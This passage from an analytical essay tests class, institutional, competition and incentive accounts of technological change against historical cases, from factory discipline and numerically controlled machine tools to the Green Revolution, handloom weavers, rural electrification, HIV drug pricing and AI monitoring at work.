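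Most of this evidence comes from before 2025, when workers could still reasonably see AI as a useful tool. If AI later lowers the pay of exposed professionals, Lall's argument implies that their opposition to redistribution will fade. The class account also predicts that they will join unions or support parties that would tax owners. The robot study suggests that some may turn to the radical right instead. One could test Stanig's idea about unions by following British university teachers and financial advisers, who have almost the same exposure score in Inglese's data. Many of the teachers belong to a union, but few of the advisers do. The two groups already vote differently, so the test would have to compare how much each group's voting changes after its pay falls.

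## Whether owners choose technology to control workers

A university that buys AI software can let its teachers decide how to use it, or it can use the software to track how fast they grade essays. Many class theorists expect employers to favor tracking, even if it costs more. The competition account holds that employers buy whatever costs least and care about control only when it saves money.

The two predictions are easy to confuse because controlling workers often saves money. Suppose a machine shop employs ten machinists at $1,000 a week each (the figures are invented). It has to choose between two machines that make the same parts with the same number of workers. Machine A needs skilled machinists, but supposedly anyone can run Machine B, so the shop hopes to pay lower wages if it buys that one.

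| Choice | Machine, per week | Wages, per week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4,000 | $10,000 | $14,000 |
| B, if unskilled people can run it for $700 each | $6,000 | $7,000 | $13,000 |
| B, if it still needs skill and pay falls only to $900 | $6,000 | $9,000 | $15,000 |

If unskilled people can run B, the owner saves $1,000 a week despite the machine's higher cost, because he pays lower wages. On both accounts, he will buy it. The accounts differ on an owner who keeps B after finding that it still needs skilled workers. That owner is paying $1,000 a week for control, and a competitor who bought A could undercut him.

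### Marx, Marglin and Braverman

Marx thought that competition forces owners to mechanize, but he also called machinery "the most powerful weapon for suppressing strikes", a line Pasquinelli (2025) quotes in *Vectors for Workers*, a lecture on AI. Liu (2025) combines the two ideas in *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?* and argues that owners adopt machines to get ahead of their competitors, and that workers lose skill and power as a result. On that reading, owners can gain control over workers without adopting machines for that purpose.

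Some owners explicitly sought technology to control workers. During a spinners' strike in the 1820s, Lancashire manufacturers asked the engineer Richard Roberts to build a spinning machine that would run without skilled men. He succeeded, but the historian William Lazonick found that spinners remained well paid and unionized for decades afterward, partly because employers still relied on them to supervise their assistants.

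The economist Stephen Marglin made the strongest version of the argument in *What Do Bosses Do?* (1974). According to *Will the Real Bosses Please Stand Up* (Berg, 1988), he thought workers lost control in two steps. Merchants first split production into small tasks that people did at home, so that no worker could make and sell the whole product. Factories then put the workers under supervision. Marglin argued that neither step produced more from the same inputs, and that each spread because it gave capitalists a larger share.

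Harry Braverman extended the argument to the twentieth century in *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, also published in 1974. He focused on the engineer Frederick Taylor, who advised managers to collect what skilled workers knew, move the planning into an office and give each worker detailed instructions. This makes workers easier to replace, because they only have to follow instructions.

*Deskilling Among Manufacturing Production Workers* (Kunst, 2019) finds substantial deskilling since the 1950s, which economists had missed because they compared production workers as a group with office workers. However, *Marx, Machines, and Skill* (Adler, 1990) argues that Marx may have expected skills to rise in the long run, with deskilling as a local and temporary exception. Deskilling is also weak evidence of the owner's motive, because a machine can put a craftsman out of work whether the owner bought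 it to save money or to weaken a union.

### Why factories spread

The historian David Landes replied to Marglin in 1986 that factories succeeded because of "the machines and the engines". *The Coevolution of Technology and Organisation* (Langlois, 2020) quotes his argument that production in scattered homes was cheaper until powered machinery arrived. The timing supports him, because employers tried to run factories for handloom weaving and hand knitting and failed.

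Powered machinery explains why people came to work in one building, but not why employers began to fine them for talking. Large workshops had existed before without such rules. In English knitting workshops of the 1840s, a worker might rent a machine worth 120 shillings for a shilling a week and come and go as he liked. The owner earned the same rent however fast the worker knitted.

The usual explanation for factory discipline is coordination, because if one worker is absent, the next has nothing to do. The economic historian Gregory Clark tests this in a teaching text, *Factory Discipline* (2003), by imagining two weaving mills that each need 66 hours of work a week from every employee. One sets fixed hours. The other stays open for 79.2 hours, lets people choose when to come, and keeps extra half-finished cloth so that nobody has to wait. The second mill's additional costs come to only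 about 3 percent of its wage bill, so better coordination could not have paid for the roughly 17 percent more per unit of output that real factories paid compared with what people earned in workshops or at home.

Clark's explanation is that discipline made people work harder. Factory workers earned about 60 percent more a week than people who used the same techniques elsewhere. Since their pay per unit was only 17 percent higher, they must have produced about a third more. Each loom then produced more cloth, which lowered the loom's cost per piece, and Clark estimates that this let a disciplined weaving mill pay up to 25 percent more per unit. The potteries are a good check on this explanation, because coordination mattered a great deal but the equipment was cheap. A single piece could pass through the hands of 29 workers, yet in 1908 a factory inspector still found hardly any supervision.

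Clark therefore agrees with Marglin that employers used discipline to get more effort, but not that this left workers worse off. In the original article, also titled *Factory Discipline*, Clark (1994) concludes that workers "effectively hired capitalists to make them work harder" because they lacked the self-control to earn as much on their own. In 1838 the parish of Manchester alone had 182 working cotton mills, so a mill with needlessly harsh rules should have lost its workers to the others.

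The higher pay is a serious problem for Marglin's argument. Clark's claim about self-control is less convincing, because people may accept rules they hate because they need the money, and some early mills used workhouse children, who had no choice. But even if Clark is wrong about why workers accepted discipline, cost still explains why employers imposed it where the machines were expensive.

Berg thinks Marglin and Landes both neglect the supply of labor. People in both the East Midlands and the West Riding of Yorkshire made textiles outside factories. In the East Midlands, where labor was plentiful, merchants heavily exploited the knitters. In the West Riding, where landholding arrangements kept labor scarce, independent artisans survived well into the nineteenth century. This is structural power, and it could greatly change workers' conditions without changing how they organized production.

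*Work Effort and the Shoe Trade* (St John, 2025) finds that British employers were reluctant to bring shoemakers into central workshops, but union pressure and new machinery moved more of the work there from the 1870s. Employers then had little success getting more effort from the shoemakers, because the union organized its members to hold back. The union had presumably pushed for central workshops because it found that scattered home workers were easy to undercut.

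### Record-playback and numerical control

The best-known modern case is the historian David Noble's study of machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts. After the Second World War, American engineers developed two ways to automate them:

- Record-playback: a machinist makes the first part by hand while a tape records the machine's movements. The machine then plays the tape to make identical parts.
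- Numerical control: a programmer in an office turns the blueprint into mathematical instructions, and the machine follows those without a machinist having made the part first.

General Electric, Gisholt and a few smaller firms built record-playback systems in 1946 and 1947. According to Noble (1979), in *Social Choice in Machine Design*, these could make parts to within a thousandth of an inch, as numerical control could, but without a computer or a programmer. That would have suited small shops, but they never saw the systems. General Electric showed its version to aircraft and machine-tool companies, who weren't interested. One visitor asked for something that would "do what we say, not what we do". A company that made numerical controls bought Gisholt and shelved its system.

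Numerical control had a much richer backer, the US Air Force. John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades, sold the Air Force the idea in 1949, and engineers at MIT demonstrated a working machine in 1952. By 1959 the military had spent at least $62 million on the technology. At first only one machine-tool builder was willing to invest its own money. In 1955 the Air Force agreed to pay for more than 100 of the machines in its suppliers' factories, and other builders joined in. The Air Force also promoted a programming language so complicated that small firms could hardly use it.

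Noble thinks managers also wanted to weaken their machinists. In 1946 machinists led the biggest strike in General Electric's history. The company then began an automation project and kept it secret. Parsons took care not to tell the union at his own plant about his work. An engineer who had worked on both systems told Noble that record-playback left the machinist in charge of speed and output, while numerical control gave that power to management.

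But Noble concedes that control over workers was only part of the reason. The Air Force wanted complicated shapes that record-playback could not produce. Numerical control was also expected to save more on the templates and fixtures that guide a cutting tool, and the subsidies attracted manufacturers who might otherwise have stayed away.

On the shop floor, the new machines gave managers less control than they had hoped. Tools wore down, castings varied and programs contained errors, so skilled people still had to watch the machines. Operators turned the speed dials down to 70 or 80 percent of the programmed rate. Some managers responded by programming the machines at 130 percent. Others locked the dials, which ruined parts because operators could no longer correct mistakes.

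Historians and engineers disagree about how much the case proves. The obituary *David F. Noble* (2011) describes a polarized response to *Forces of Production*, Noble's book based on this research. The labor historian David Brody called Noble's approach dogmatic and objected that the military and private industry had wanted different things. Merritt Roe Smith admired the research but thought Noble neglected chronology and economic explanations. The evidence is also incomplete. In the acknowledgments of *Forces of Production* (Noble, 2011), first published in 1984, Noble writes that somebody had destroyed vital Air Force records before he began. He had to rely heavily on what engineers remembered decades later.

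An industry executive, B. Kuttner, objected in The New York Review of Books that small shops had adopted numerical control because it was practical for batches of 50 to 2,000 parts, and that experienced machinists usually ran the machines. He claimed that small shops had about 90 percent of them. The journalist James Fallows replied with a 1983 survey in which plants with more than 100 employees had 60 percent, so Kuttner's figure was apparently far too high. But those plants also had 60 percent of all machine tools, which means that by 1983 numerically controlled machines made up about the same share of tools in smaller plants as in larger ones. Most of the smaller plants had no Air Force subsidy.

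Japan provides an even better test, because its toolmakers designed for ordinary commercial customers. Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022) report in *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* that the MIT machines were too expensive to sell widely. In the late 1960s Japanese companies, with government support, developed cheaper and less precise ones, and these took over much of the world market. American industries more exposed to the technology raised their output per worker. If record-playback had been the better technology for small firms, one of these toolmakers could have made money by reviving it. By then, 15 years of American military spending may have put numerical control too far ahead for record-playback to catch up. Even so, the case supports a claim about who paid for the research more strongly than one about class.

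Noble has better evidence on how companies used the machines once they owned them. At General Electric's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, management often locked the controls of its computerized tools and did not let operators edit the programs. If a program failed on the night shift, the machine was likely to stand idle until morning. At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, which had about as many employees and the same types of machines, operators edited the programs routinely. The union there was powerful and had its own "data shop steward" to examine new systems before management introduced them.

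The price of the machines can't explain this difference, since both plants had already bought them. Institutions may also explain it, because Norwegian law gave unions a right to information and the state owned the factory. Noble calls Kongsberg unusual even for Norway. With only two plants, nobody can separate the union's effect from the effects of these other factors.

In another experiment, an American company gave its machinists some training in programming, let them schedule their own work and removed the foremen. Absenteeism and the share of ruined parts fell, but the company ended it after a few years. The company said that extending the workers' bonus to other departments would cost too much, while a union official said that management was losing control. Noble found that companies rarely check whether their equipment has paid off, and without such figures we can't tell whether this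 company gave up profit to keep control. Managers may also have wanted to protect their own jobs. That would support the individual-incentive account, because shareholders would be paying for control that benefits managers.

### What organized workers change

In 1960 the longshoremen's union on the US West Coast, led by Harry Bridges, agreed to let employers bring in machines and use smaller work crews. The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement ended work rules such as those requiring men to handle the same cargo more than once. In return, employers paid about $29 million over five and a half years, mostly for early retirement and guaranteed earnings, and promised not to lay off fully registered longshoremen. The economist Paul Hartman later found that the employers had saved far more than they paid.

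The agreement fits Wright's prediction that strong unions with secure members accept machines more readily than weaker ones do. The union couldn't stop shipping containers, or didn't try to. They spread to ports all over the world, whatever the local unions were like, because they made loading so much cheaper. The union did change who paid for the transition, but mainly for its established members, and casual workers had no such guarantee.

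Boustan and colleagues found something similar in metalworking. When computerized tools spread through an industry, most of the job losses were among non-union workers. The data don't show whether unionized firms adopted the tools more slowly or reduced their workforces more gradually.

Using a 2019 survey of more than 20,000 European workplaces, the economists Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini found that those with a works council or similar body were more likely to use robots, even after allowing for differences such as size and industry. This contradicts the simple idea that organized workers block machines. It's only a correlation, though, and well-run firms may be more likely to have both robots and a works council.

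Hollywood's screenwriters won rules on the use of AI itself. When the Writers Guild of America first asked for them in 2023, the studios offered annual meetings to discuss technology. After a strike of 148 days, they signed a three-year contract with these terms:

- Text written by AI does not count as literary or source material, so a studio can't use it to reduce a writer's credit or pay.
- A writer may use AI if the company agrees, but the company can't require it.
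- The company must tell writers if any material it gives them came from AI.

Freelance writers and translators, who mostly have no union, had no such protection, and Liu reports that they lost work to chatbots. The class account predicts this contrast, but the studios also had their own reason to keep human writers. American copyright law protects only work with a human author, and a studio has little use for a script it can't own. AI in 2023 was also much better at translating a brochure than at writing a film script. The strike is still the best explanation for the second term, because copyright law would not have stopped a studio from making its writers use AI for early drafts.

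### Monitoring at work in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the OECD published a survey of managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries. About 90 percent of the American managers said that their firm used at least one program to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The share averaged 79 percent across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and was 40 percent in Japan. These figures cover everything from shift-planning software to programs that score employees, so they don't measure how harshly employers use the tools. Union strength doesn't explain the pattern well. Collective agreements cover far more workers in the four European countries than in Japan, yet the tools are about twice as common in the European countries.

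Burdin, Landini and Belloc ran a stricter test with Stefano Dughera in *Contested Transparency* (2023). They found that European workplaces with employee representation were more likely than those without it to use data analytics to monitor performance. To check whether representation was the cause, they compared workplaces just above and just below the size at which national law gives employees the right to a representative body, and again found more monitoring where workers had representation.

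They suggest that workers accept monitoring more readily when a works council can stop managers from abusing the results. A firm can then use the data to fix a bottleneck without workers suspecting that it plans to fire the slowest person. If so, representation makes monitoring more common but weakens it as a means of discipline. This explanation is plausible and resembles Wright's account of works councils, but the survey recorded only whether a workplace monitored performance, not what happened to people with low scores. It also dates from 2019, before employers had AI that could read every email and summarize every call.

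Liu describes software that Amazon uses to automatically fire delivery workers who fall below set standards, such as delivery time. Many of the vans that deliver its packages in the United States also have cameras pointed at the driver, and most of those drivers work for contractors and have no union contract. At UPS, the Teamsters union won a ban on driver-facing cameras in 2023. The two companies do similar work and have access to the same technology, so if cost alone decided the matter, they would probably use similar cameras. But UPS also differs from Amazon in that it employs its drivers directly and keeps many of them for decades, which gives it less reason to watch them closely.

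Even where nobody limits the software, it may not give employers as much control as they want. In *General Purpose, Specific Consequences*, Grigera accepts that employers use AI to tighten discipline but warns against assuming that it works. Noble's machinists, who kept their dials at 70 percent, are a good reason for that caution. But AI is harder to get around than a tape if it can compare each worker with thousands of others.

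### What cost alone would have predicted

| Outcome | Would cost alone have predicted it? |
|---|---|
| Factory discipline where machines were expensive | yes, if cost includes the extra effort |
| Numerical control for complex aircraft parts | yes |
| Numerical control instead of record-playback in small shops | probably, after prices fell |
| Containers on the docks | yes |
| Payments and job guarantees for dockers | no |
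| Locked controls in Lynn and open ones in Kongsberg | no, unless open controls would have slowed work in Lynn |
| No duty for screenwriters to use AI | no |
| Different cameras at Amazon and UPS | only in part |

Cost predicts well which machines employers will buy. Workers' power is more useful for predicting who may change the settings, what employers may do with the data and who keeps a job. A forecaster should therefore look first at price when predicting whether hospitals will adopt AI scheduling, but at how easily nurses could strike when predicting whether they can refuse a shift it assigns.

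None of these cases proves that owners knowingly accept lower profits to gain control, as in the table's machine shop. The locked controls in Lynn come closest. To settle the question, a researcher would need to find companies that use the same AI system with different settings, and compare their profits as well as the strength of their unions. If companies with weak unions kept restrictive settings for years while more permissive competitors earned more, the competition account would be hard to defend.

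## How the four accounts fare on past technologies

Nobody has yet collected the data needed to compare the profits of strict and permissive employers. But the outcomes of older technologies are known, and class theorists twice wrote down their predictions in advance. Karl Marx published his about industrial capitalism in 1867, and critics of new crop varieties made theirs around 1970.

### Marx's forecasts

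Marx expected wages to stagnate or lag behind output, the rate of profit to fall, and large firms to take over from small ones. Scholars disagree about what he meant on wages. On the strong reading, wages adjusted for prices never rise for long, because the unemployed are always competing for jobs. On the weak reading, wages can rise, but more slowly than output, so labor's share of income falls. Acemoglu and Robinson support the weak reading with a quotation from Marx, that real wages "never rise proportionately to the productive power of labor". The economist Duncan Foley thinks Marx began with the strong view and retreated from it when he noticed that British wages were rising.

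The strong form was already wrong when Marx published it, because British real wages had probably been rising for about two decades. The weak form fit the past well but failed as a forecast. Labor's share of British income had fallen to less than half by 1870, but it then began to rise and reached two thirds in the twentieth century. David Ricardo, the leading British economist of the generation before Marx, had made a similar mistake in 1817. Rents had been rising fast, and he forecast that landowners would take a growing share of income, but their share soon began a long decline.

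A defender of Marx can answer that labor's share rose because workers won unions and the vote. This answer keeps the general claim that class power matters but gives up Marx's forecast, which left no room for a century of successful bargaining. A defender could also say that Marx was early, since conventional statistics show labor's share of world income falling in recent decades. But Rotta and Kumar (2023), in *Was Marx right?*, recalculated the accounts of 43 countries for 2000 to 2014 in Marx's own categories, which treat finance, trade and government administration as creating no new value. On their measure, labor's share stayed roughly constant, largely because so much production moved to China.

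The forecast that the profit rate would fall has been more accurate for recent decades than for earlier periods. In Britain the profit rate rose until about 1870, when it peaked at 25 percent, then settled at around 20 percent until the First World War. Acemoglu and Robinson cite estimates that it did not fall in the twentieth century. But Basu, Huato and colleagues (2021), in *World Profit Rates, 1960–2019*, combined national data into a world profit rate and found a steep decline up to 1980 and a weak one afterward. Rotta and Kumar also found a decline over a much shorter period.

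The profit rate can fall even while owners take a larger share of income from workers, because it equals the owners' share multiplied by the income that each unit of capital produces. Suppose an economy has 200 of capital and an income of 100, of which owners get 30. Their profit rate is 15 percent. Later it has 300 of capital and an income of 120, of which owners get 42. Their share has risen from 30 to 35 percent, but their profit rate has fallen to 14 percent. According to Basu and colleagues, the world economy followed this pattern between 1960 and 2019. Standard growth theory also expects returns to fall as capital accumulates, so a falling profit rate is only weak evidence for Marx over his rivals.

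Marx's forecast about the size of firms held up best, although Acemoglu and Robinson count it as a failure too. By the end of the 1890s, companies such as Standard Oil and Eastman Kodak dominated the American economy, and several held more than 70 percent of their markets. Popular anger then led to antitrust laws. Acemoglu and Robinson write that these laws reversed the trend and that concentration changed little after the Second World War, but a century of newly digitized American tax statistics contradicts them. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann 2024) finds that the largest 1 percent of corporations held 70 percent of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97 percent in recent years. In manufacturing, the 100 largest firms' share of assets rose from about 20 percent in 1909 to more than 50 percent in the 1970s, so concentration kept rising in the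 decades when Acemoglu and Robinson say antitrust had stopped it.

Kwon and colleagues warn that they measured concentration of production, not market power. When a national chain opens in a town that had only one shop, national concentration goes up while the town's shoppers get more choice. Profits as a share of sales show no long-run trend in the same data. Marx was right that firms would get bigger, but a competition theorist who believes in economies of scale could have predicted the same.

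### The Green Revolution

In the mid-1960s, farmers in Asia and Latin America began planting new varieties of wheat and rice that yielded far more grain with enough water and fertilizer, a change journalists called the Green Revolution. Critics such as Francine Frankel and Keith Griffin warned that it would enrich large landowners at the expense of everyone else in the village. Osmani (1993), in *Growth and Entitlements*, traces this worry back to Lenin and Karl Kautsky, who thought capitalism would split the peasantry into large farmers and landless laborers, though not all the critics were Marxists.

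Unlike many class predictions, this one came with a mechanism that researchers could check link by link:

1. Large farmers adopt the new seed first, because banks lend to them and they can survive a bad harvest.
2. They use their profits to buy out small farmers, and they evict tenants to farm the land themselves.
3. They buy tractors for their bigger farms, so laborers lose work.

The seeds work as well on one acre as on a hundred, so the critics could not rely on economies of scale as Lenin had. They had to attribute the advantage of large farms to credit and social power.

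On the first link, the evidence from the early years conflicts. Osmani reports that until about the mid-1970s researchers almost always found small farmers lagging. Hayami and Ruttan (1984), in *The Green Revolution*, disagree. In three districts of Pakistan in 1969–70, farms of less than 12.5 acres had put 73 percent of their wheat land under the new varieties, compared with 79 percent on farms of 50 acres or more. In a study of 36 Asian rice villages, small farmers clearly lagged in only one. (The institute that ran the study had bred some of the rice, and it chose the areas.)

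Both agree that small farmers caught up. They had watched their neighbors' harvests for several years, and irrigation had made the new varieties less risky than the old ones. Governments also subsidized the inputs. In Bangladesh, small farmers received less credit per acre than large ones but used more fertilizer. In the Punjab, the center of India's Green Revolution, some large farmers borrowed from banks at low interest and lent to small farmers at a higher rate. A class theorist would call that exploitation, and may be right, but the loans also paid for small farmers' seed.

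The second link also failed. H. S. Shergill reconstructed land sales in 14 Punjabi villages from the early 1950s to the late 1970s. Sales grew by 7.9 percent a year before the new seeds arrived and fell by 1.1 percent a year afterward. Osmani's explanation is that poor farmers mostly sell land in an emergency, when they need a fixed sum of money, so they sell less of it when prosperous neighbors bid up the price. A farmer who needs 10,000 rupees has to sell two acres at 5,000 rupees an acre but only one at 10,000. The Punjab may be exceptional, since population growth slowed there, but a survey in Bangladesh also found that small farmers sold less land in villages with the new technology, about 2 percent of their land compared with 5 percent in villages without it.

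Osmani also doubts that higher yields give a landlord a reason to evict tenants. The landlord already collects part of the tenant's bigger harvest, and he would have to hire and supervise laborers if he farmed the land himself.

In the Philippine province of Laguna, the share of rice farms using tractors rose from 26 percent in 1966 to 90 percent in 1975, yet labor per hectare rose from 88 days to 106. Preparing the land took half as long, but the heavily fertilized fields needed more than twice as much weeding. Wages also rose in the Punjab as the seeds spread, while they stagnated or fell in parts of India that had few of the seeds.

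The critics were closer to the truth about inequality. One Indian study found that land's share of farm income rose during the 1960s, and another found that laborers got a disproportionately small part of the extra output. Hayami and Ruttan blame population growth, which would have pushed wages down and rents up even without the new seeds. Osmani considers the evidence on inequality among farmers mixed, but slightly in favor of the view that it worsened. Hazell and Ramasamy, in *The Green Revolution reconsidered*, found that small farmers and landless laborers gained proportionally as much as large farmers, but equal percentage gains can still widen the absolute gap. If incomes of 100 and 1,000 both grow by a fifth, the difference between them grows from 900 to 1,080.

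The evidence on absolute living standards is much less ambiguous. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) estimates that the new varieties raised yields by 44 percent between 1965 and 2010, and that a ten-year delay would have left income per person in the developing world 17 percent lower in 2010. *Health Impacts of the Green Revolution* (von der Goltz, Dar and colleagues) matches the spread of the seeds to the survival of more than 600,000 children in 37 countries. It attributes a drop in infant mortality of 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points, from a starting level of 18 percent, to the spread of the seeds. The effect was larger among poor households, according to UC San Diego's *Green revolution saved over 100 million infant lives in developing world*. These gains in infant survival make it unlikely that the technology ruined most of the rural poor.

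Some people did lose from the Green Revolution. IGC's *The Unintended Child Health Consequences of the Green Revolution in India* links fertilizer in drinking water to deaths in the first month of life. Mantell, a science journalist, reported on a broad assessment that found that farmers who didn't get the higher yields lost income as crop prices fell. The competition account predicts losses of this kind.

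Michael Lipton and Richard Longhurst made a weaker version of the critics' case. They accepted that small farmers and laborers had gained directly from the seeds, but argued that other effects of the same growth canceled most of the benefit. The later findings on income and mortality make this argument hard to defend for the developing world as a whole.

Small farmers clearly lagged in only one of the 36 villages, in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, where land was distributed extremely unequally. The critics had predicted that the poor would fall behind far more generally, and that prediction failed. They would have had a modest success if they had predicted it only for places with such unequal landholdings.

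### Cotton weavers

Nobody wrote down competing forecasts for the next three technologies, so the predictions below are reconstructions, and a reader should trust them less.

A forecaster in Lancashire in 1806 would have seen machines spinning nearly all the cotton yarn and about 184,000 people weaving it into cloth on handlooms, mostly at home. The weavers earned about 240 pence a week, twice as much as factory workers, and anyone could learn the trade quickly. Inventors had built power looms, but few were in use. Fewer than one man in ten could vote, and the law banned unions.

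- On the class account, weavers' pay should collapse, because they are neither scarce nor organized.
- An institutional analyst would expect the same, and would add that pay won't recover until workers can vote and bargain.
- On the competition account, cloth should get cheaper, and weavers who lose their work should find other jobs as buyers spend their savings elsewhere.
- On the individual-incentive account, the weavers should fail to restrict output. Each will answer a lower price per piece by weaving more, which pushes the price down further.

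Weavers' weekly wage had fallen to 99 pence by 1820, according to the statistician George Wood's figures, cited in Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024). A parliamentary committee later calculated that a weaver's weekly income bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. Weavers worked longer hours as their rates fell, but their number still rose to 240,000.

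The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* attributes the collapse in handloom pay to the power loom. The dates don't fit this explanation very well. Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813, about one for every 88 handloom weavers, and an early power loom was hardly faster than a handloom. But by 1815 the average wage across the cotton trade had already dropped from 200 pence to 150, while factory pay had barely moved. Much of the fall must have had other causes, such as the number of people crowding into an easily learned trade. Power looms kept handloom pay from recovering later, when they had improved and tens of thousands were running.

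Spinning had gone differently a generation earlier. Machines cut the labor needed to spin 100 pounds of cotton from more than 50,000 hours to about 300, and workers rioted against them in 1779. The riots stopped because cheap yarn created a boom in weaving that employed the people who had lost their work. Workers in 1780 couldn't vote either, and they were no better organized than in 1815. The balance of power between classes was therefore about the same in both cases, but the outcomes were opposite. A class theorist can rightly reply that the boom gave weavers structural power by making them scarce. But that power depended on the technology, so a forecaster who looked only at class power would have missed it.

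The weavers also provide the case needed to test Marx's account against the competition account, because they were plentiful and unorganized and prices in their trade were falling. The competition account does poorly on this test. Cotton cloth got much cheaper, but clothing was a small part of what a working family bought, and no other industry in Lancashire was growing fast enough to hire the weavers. Factory owners had also agreed not to hire workers who had quit a neighboring mill.

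Economists disagree about how far the trouble spread beyond cotton. Charles Feinstein estimates that real wages rose 21 percent between 1770 and 1833, while Gregory Clark estimates 40 percent. The estimates differ partly because the two measure prices differently. Both imply slow growth for a period of rapid invention, between 0.3 and 0.5 percent a year. Clark's series shows little or no rise until well into the 1810s, and Feinstein's shows little or none until the later 1820s. War with France, bad harvests and a growing population also held wages down, so machines were not the only cause.

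Acemoglu and Johnson attribute part of the pause to workers' lack of votes and bargaining rights. This explanation fits the pause better than it fits the recovery. Parliament lifted the ban on unions in 1824, yet real pay in the cotton mills hardly rose before about 1850. Wages across the whole economy grew steadily from the later 1830s, about three decades before many working men could vote. New kinds of jobs, beginning with the railways, probably mattered more to the recovery at first.

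### Power lines to American farms

In the mid-1930s about nine in ten urban American homes had electricity, but only about one in ten farms did. Private utilities, which supplied most of the country's power, said that farms were too far apart for the lines to be profitable, and they often asked farmers to cover the cost.

A class theorist would expect the utilities to keep control and to serve farms only under pressure. She would have trouble assigning the farmers to a class, though, since many owned land and hired labor while about two in five rented their farms. An institutional analyst would expect public money, because thinly populated farm states have as many Senate votes as New York. On the competition account, farms go without electricity as long as lines cost more than farmers will pay, and if someone finds a cheaper way to build them, a company will use it. On the individual-incentive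 account, farmers are more likely than usual to organize, because a cooperative can refuse to connect anyone who leaves the effort to the neighbors and doesn't join.

President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration in 1935 to lend money for rural power lines. Officials at first expected to lend mainly to private utilities. A committee of utility executives told them that very few farms that seriously needed electricity lacked it. Farmers' cooperatives applied instead and became the main borrowers. About a third of farms had electricity by 1940 and more than nine in ten by the mid-1950s.

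Cheap loans were only part of the reason. The agency's engineers simplified the design, put the poles farther apart and had crews build in a standard sequence, which cut the cost of a mile of line from as much as $2,000 to less than $1,000. Suppose three farms share each mile and repay the cost over 25 years (the figures are rounded):

| Cost per mile | Interest rate | Each farm pays per year |
|---|---|---|
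| $2,000 | 6% | $52 |
| $2,000 | 3% | $38 |
| $900 | 6% | $23 |
| $900 | 3% | $17 |

Cheaper construction helped more than cheaper credit. This is a problem for the competition account, because private companies could have built the same simple lines years earlier. Its defenders can reply that most utilities had a local monopoly, so they faced no pressure from rivals to build them. Once cooperatives appeared, some utilities quickly ran lines to the best customers in a district, leaving the cooperative with the poorest ones.

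The historian Richard Hirsh, in *Powering American Farms* (2022), thinks the usual story is unfair to the companies. Some of them worked with universities in the 1920s to find profitable uses for electricity on farms, and they were connecting more farms each year before the Depression. He may well be right, but at the pace of the 1920s most farmers would have waited decades for electricity.

The institutional account explains this case best. The farmers' cooperatives still own their lines, so a change in who could borrow led to a lasting change in who owned the technology. No workers' movement had fought for that change. The effect of class is clearer in who had to wait, since tenants had little reason to pay for wiring a house they didn't own, and landlords often saw no reason to pay either.

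### HIV medicines

In 1996 doctors learned to control HIV with a combination of three drugs. A year's treatment cost more than $10,000, and most people with the virus lived in Africa, where hardly anyone could pay that. Western companies held patents on the drugs. But since the early 1970s India had allowed patents only on methods of making medicines, so Indian companies could legally copy a drug if they made it differently.

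Someone using the class account in 1999 would have expected the companies to defend their prices until an organized movement forced them to cut them. An institutional analyst would have predicted low prices wherever the law allowed copies of the drugs. A competition analyst would have expected prices to fall close to production costs once several firms were selling the drugs, with or without protests. Someone using the individual-incentive account would have expected a few companies with billions at stake to defeat millions of poor patients in dozens of countries.

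In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered the three-drug HIV combination to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 per patient a year. That April, 39 drug companies dropped a lawsuit against a South African law that made cheaper medicines easier to import. The Treatment Action Campaign, a South African patients' movement allied with the country's largest union federation, had helped make the case a worldwide scandal. But $350 was more than many African governments spent on a person's health in ten years. Treatment reached millions only after rich countries began paying for it, through the Global Fund from 2002 and an American program, PEPFAR, from 2003. The price later fell below $100, and by 2024 more than 30 million people were receiving treatment.

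Generic manufacturers, campaigners and donors all seem to have been necessary, so the case can be read as supporting every account except the individual-incentive one. Comparisons with other places help to separate them. American activists were very well organized, and in 1989 their protests got the maker of AZT, the first HIV drug, to cut its price by 20 percent. Generic competition in 2001 brought a cut of more than 96 percent. In the United States, where patents kept out generic versions of the newer drugs, the list price of a year's standard treatment was still around $36,000 in 2018. Campaigning therefore did little to lower prices without generic competition, which depended on patent law.

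The campaign mattered more for access. South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, doubted that HIV caused AIDS, and his government resisted providing the drugs even when they were cheap. The Treatment Action Campaign sued, and in 2002 the Constitutional Court ordered the government to offer pregnant women a drug that helps protect their babies from HIV. Low prices and a good constitution would not have been enough there without an organized group to act on them.

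The conflict also ran between owners, since Cipla's shareholders gained from what cost Western shareholders their African prices.

### The scores

| Forecast or case | Class | Institutions | Competition | Individual incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British wages after 1867 | wrong | partly right | right | no prediction |
| Profit rate | partly right | no prediction | partly right | no prediction |
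| Size of American firms | right | wrong about antitrust | partly right | no prediction |
| Green Revolution | mostly wrong | partly right | mostly right | right about adoption |
| Cotton weavers | right | right about the fall, less so about the recovery | wrong about new jobs | right |
| Rural electrification | partly right | right | wrong about cheaper lines | right |
| HIV medicines | partly right | right | right about price, not access | wrong |

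Adding up the columns would be a mistake. In the first four rows, only the class theorists had made predictions beforehand, so only they could be proved wrong. In the last three rows, every account benefits from hindsight. For example, it is easy to decide that an institutional analyst would have looked at the Senate when we already know that Congress went on to finance the lines.

The choice of cases matters even more. Historians write about the handloom weavers because their wages collapsed. If the case were spinning in the 1780s instead, the class account would do worse and the competition account better. Insulin in the United States, whose three makers raised their list prices for years, would help the class account and hurt the competition account. Machine tools and docks would also help the class account, at least on who controls the settings and who keeps a job. An account that is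 right about half of all technologies, no better than a coin toss, would still fit about ten out of 20, and its defender could write a persuasive book using only those ten.

A fairer test would begin with a list of technologies drawn up for another purpose. One group of researchers would describe the situation before each technology spread, without naming the technology, and supporters of each account would make forecasts from the description. Obscure cases would be more informative because famous ones would be hard to disguise.

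### Can the class account fail?

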